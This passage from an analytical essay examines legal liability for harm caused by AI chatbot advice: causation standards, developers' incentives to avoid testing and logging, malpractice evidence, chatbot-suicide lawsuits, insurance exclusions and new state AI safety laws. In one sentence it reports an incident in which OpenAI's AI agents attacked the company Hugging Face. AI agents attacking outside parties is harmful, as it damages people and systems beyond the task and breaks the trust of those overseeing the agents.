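In the experiment, 36% of participants also blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario. When they could no longer do so, they moved part of that blame to the user or the victim instead of the company in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the system. Some of those participants had just raised everyone else's share proportionally, but the user or victim gained more than that in 27% of judgments.

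One scenario resembles a claim about bad advice. A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system, ignores the system's recommendation to see a doctor, and is harmed. Participants assigned him 64% of the fault on average. In California, that finding would reduce his damages by 64%. In Florida, which since 2023 has barred most negligence claims by people more than 50% at fault, he would receive nothing, even if he proved causation. However, the researchers wrote the scenario so that the company did not contribute to the harm. Participants might assign less fault to a user if the chatbot had told him not to worry.

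### Research that could help the other side

A company has to know about a dangerous fault to fix it, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage it from finding out. Testing can help show that a company was careful, but it also creates records that a claimant's lawyer can use to prove causation, or to show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators require the makers of many other products to test them, but AI developers have faced much less regulatory pressure to test.

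The problem is especially serious for the probability of causation. The best estimate would come from a developer comparing what users do after different answers. Suppose nobody has done this for blood clots, and courts follow Pressman's proposal to return to the ordinary test when the percentages are speculative. Families who can prove only the reassurance and the death then get nothing. If the developer runs the study and gets a reliable figure of 47%, it owes $80 million.

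A presumption of causation reverses this incentive. The developer owes $170 million unless it can show which victims would have died anyway, so it has good reason to collect evidence. It might still keep quiet about any results that hurt its case.

Records of what users said raise the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can log what people do with a model on its own servers, but usually can't once it has released the model for anyone to download. If someone then uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model it was. Requiring proof of causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. In the blood-clot example, logs proving who waited raise the developer's liability under the ordinary test from nothing to $150 million. A developer may have good privacy reasons for deleting conversations quickly, but it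 would also have a financial reason to do so.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve the problem. A claimant with evidence of causation would no longer need to prove carelessness, so that evidence would cost the company even more.

Companies also have an incentive to test their models, because skipping tests can expose them to liability. In *Raine*, OpenAI's defence relies on its testing of GPT-4o before release and on a safety scorecard it published, while the parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But these arguments are about whether the company was careful, and a company can run many tests of its model's answers without ever studying what users do next.

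Developers also disclose some damaging facts despite the risk. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states that sued the company in October 2026 cite its admissions about an incident in which its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. Other developers could reasonably conclude that disclosing such facts increases their legal risk.

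An American federal judge can tell jurors to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to a company that destroyed them on purpose to keep them out of the case. That doesn't help when the company never did the research. The EU's new disclosure rule has the same limit, because a court cannot order a company to hand over a study that does not exist. The English approach in *Keefe* goes further, since it applied to a shipowner that had not measured the noise at all. But it depended on the shipowner having a duty to take measurements.

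The American evidence scholar Margaret Berger proposed a more radical answer in 1997. A company that failed to research the risks of a toxic product would be liable to people who later fell ill, and they would not have to prove that the product could cause their illness. This would give companies a strong reason to do the research, but it would also make some of them pay for illnesses their products did not cause.

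Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that did not discover and disclose a harmful incident, or did not hire independent experts to look for such harms. These damages would apply only after a claimant had won. If a recurring fault never produces a probability of causation above 50%, no claimant wins under the ordinary test, so the developer never faces the extra damages in the situation where they are most needed.

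### Evidence from medicine and cars

Most research on whether liability makes defendants more careful concerns doctors, and the results are discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between the risk of malpractice liability and the quality of care. It found no evidence that liability risk was linked to avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions.

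An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had combined studies of subtle legal changes with studies of claims and insurance premiums, which could hide a real effect. But it also pointed out that doctors tend to know little about the law and hardly respond to real differences in their liability risk. For example, *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, for instance by ordering tests mainly to protect themselves, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest risk.

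What the legal standard requires may matter more than the amount of damages. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages for pain and suffering.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings and reached a similar conclusion about caps. A hospital association paid for their work, so it calls for some caution, but the most extreme case they describe supports the same conclusion. Doctors who treat active-duty soldiers on American military bases are immune from malpractice suits by those patients. Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity reduced testing and hospital spending, but found no evidence that it affected birth outcomes.

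Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. Some states limited this rule, which may have improved care by changing who pays. Of nine findings on birth outcomes after states made this change, six showed improvement and three showed no effect. One possible explanation is that careless doctors could no longer count on a hospital to pay their share. If so, it may matter whether damages fall on the developer that can fix a model or on the small company that built an app with it.

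There is much less evidence about loss of chance. *Crosby v. United States* (D. Alaska 1999) describes the objection that the doctrine encourages doctors to order tests to protect themselves legally. In Relias Media's *Warning! ‘Loss of chance’ theory becoming a growing threat in malpractice*, a lawyer expects the doctrine to send more cases to juries. Neither prediction is based on data. Researchers could compare states that accept the doctrine with states that reject it. But Courtemanche and Garuccio's review does not include loss of chance among the reforms it discusses, so it cannot show whether patients did better in states that adopted the doctrine.

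Developers may respond to liability more than doctors do. Insurers pay most malpractice awards, and a single doctor sees too few similar cases to notice a small rise in risk. A large developer can count its model's errors across millions of conversations and correct them for every user at once.

Cars may therefore be a better comparison. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found evidence that private lawsuits had directly helped to uncover defects and start recalls. Claimants' lawyers hire engineers to examine a design, so they may find a fault that the manufacturer or the regulator missed. This benefit comes from investigating the product, so it does not require every claimant to win on causation.

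### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Raine's parents sued. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, about a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some influence, but the companies were also under other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. California passed a law on them the following month, and newspapers had reported the deaths widely. A better test would compare how quickly companies that were sued and companies that weren't made similar changes.

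Even if the lawsuits did cause these changes, that would be little evidence of which causation rule works best, because no court had decided whether a chatbot caused a death. The companies were responding to cases about teenagers and suicide, which damage a company's reputation whatever the verdict. A model that is slightly too reassuring about leg pain attracts less attention.

### Settlements and insurance

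Courts may never rule on causation in many of these cases. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and leave no precedent to guide later courts. Other developers, for example, learned nothing from the Character.AI settlement about what they would have to pay for.

Settlements can also make the rules' results more alike. Suppose both sides think a jury is 45% likely to find that the advice caused a $1 million loss, and nothing else is in dispute. They might settle for about $450,000, which is close to a proportional award, even though the jury would have to award everything or nothing. Settlements have this effect only if the outcome is uncertain. If a judge is sure to dismiss every claim based on a relative risk below 2, the developer has no reason to offer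 anything.

About half of the money that American defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, according to estimates that Ball cites, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. In a federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines, about 85% reaches the victims. A similar scheme for AI advice would still have to decide whose injuries to cover, as the British nuclear scheme does.

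Insurers dislike uncertainty about liability too. In the 1980s, as Ball recounts, vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others could not afford insurance, or could not get it at all. Some insurers have already begun to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy.

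If a small company's insurance policy excludes claims involving AI, a family could win in court and collect very little. Exclusions also remove one source of pressure on companies to be careful, since an insurer that covers a risk may insist on precautions or charge more to companies that do not take them.

### Regulating the risk itself

Some people who have studied these problems conclude that no liability rule is enough. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because nobody yet understood the dangers well enough to write detailed rules. By 2026 he was calling for a law requiring the most advanced developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with officials or independent experts checking that they do it properly. This duty would apply whether or not anyone had been injured, and it would cover the research that liability discourages.

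Ball also thinks tort law should not be the main way to govern the development of advanced AI. One of his concerns is that juries with no technical expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. He proposes that private bodies, authorised by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care, without requiring proof that anyone has been harmed. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

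Ball's main argument is about misuse. He compares AI to electricity and points out that nobody sues the power company when a criminal uses its product. The comparison does not fit Scott Winters's claim, which is not about misuse, but Ball's objections about settlements, costs and inexpert juries apply to it much better.

Some state governments have instead sued OpenAI over what it told the public. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. In most states, an attorney general who sues over deceptive claims can seek penalties and a court order without proving that the deception injured any particular person.

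That makes group statistics far more useful. If OpenAI had called the system in the blood-clot example safe, a state could rely on the 80 excess deaths to show that the claim was false. It would not have to identify which 80 of the 170 victims died because of the advice.

Florida's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, is less clear-cut. It relies on product liability and failure to warn, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Those theories normally require proof that the defect or missing warning caused harm, at least when the state seeks compensation. The state may need less proof to get an order requiring changes to the product.

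New laws in three states also don't require proof of individual causation, since a developer that fails to publish a safety framework breaks the law even if its models have never hurt anyone. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish these frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements but allows 15 days for reports and protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

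These laws address some of Ramakrishnan's concerns about disclosure, but they would do little about false reassurance. California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines partly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Eighty deaths after 80 separate conversations would not be a single incident. The law also targets dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not ordinary medical mistakes.

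Medical-device law is more relevant to this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence about software that a company intends for diagnosing disease. But the developer of a general chatbot can reply that it never intended that use, much as OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a doctor.

In 1984, Shavell argued that regulation works better when companies are likely to escape lawsuits or cannot pay for the harm they cause, and that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. Both conditions apply to false reassurance about blood clots, because families often cannot prove their cases and the developer holds most of the data. A regulator could require large developers to test how different answers affect whether people seek care. The results would show which faults to fix first and give courts some of the figures they need to estimate the probability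 of causation.
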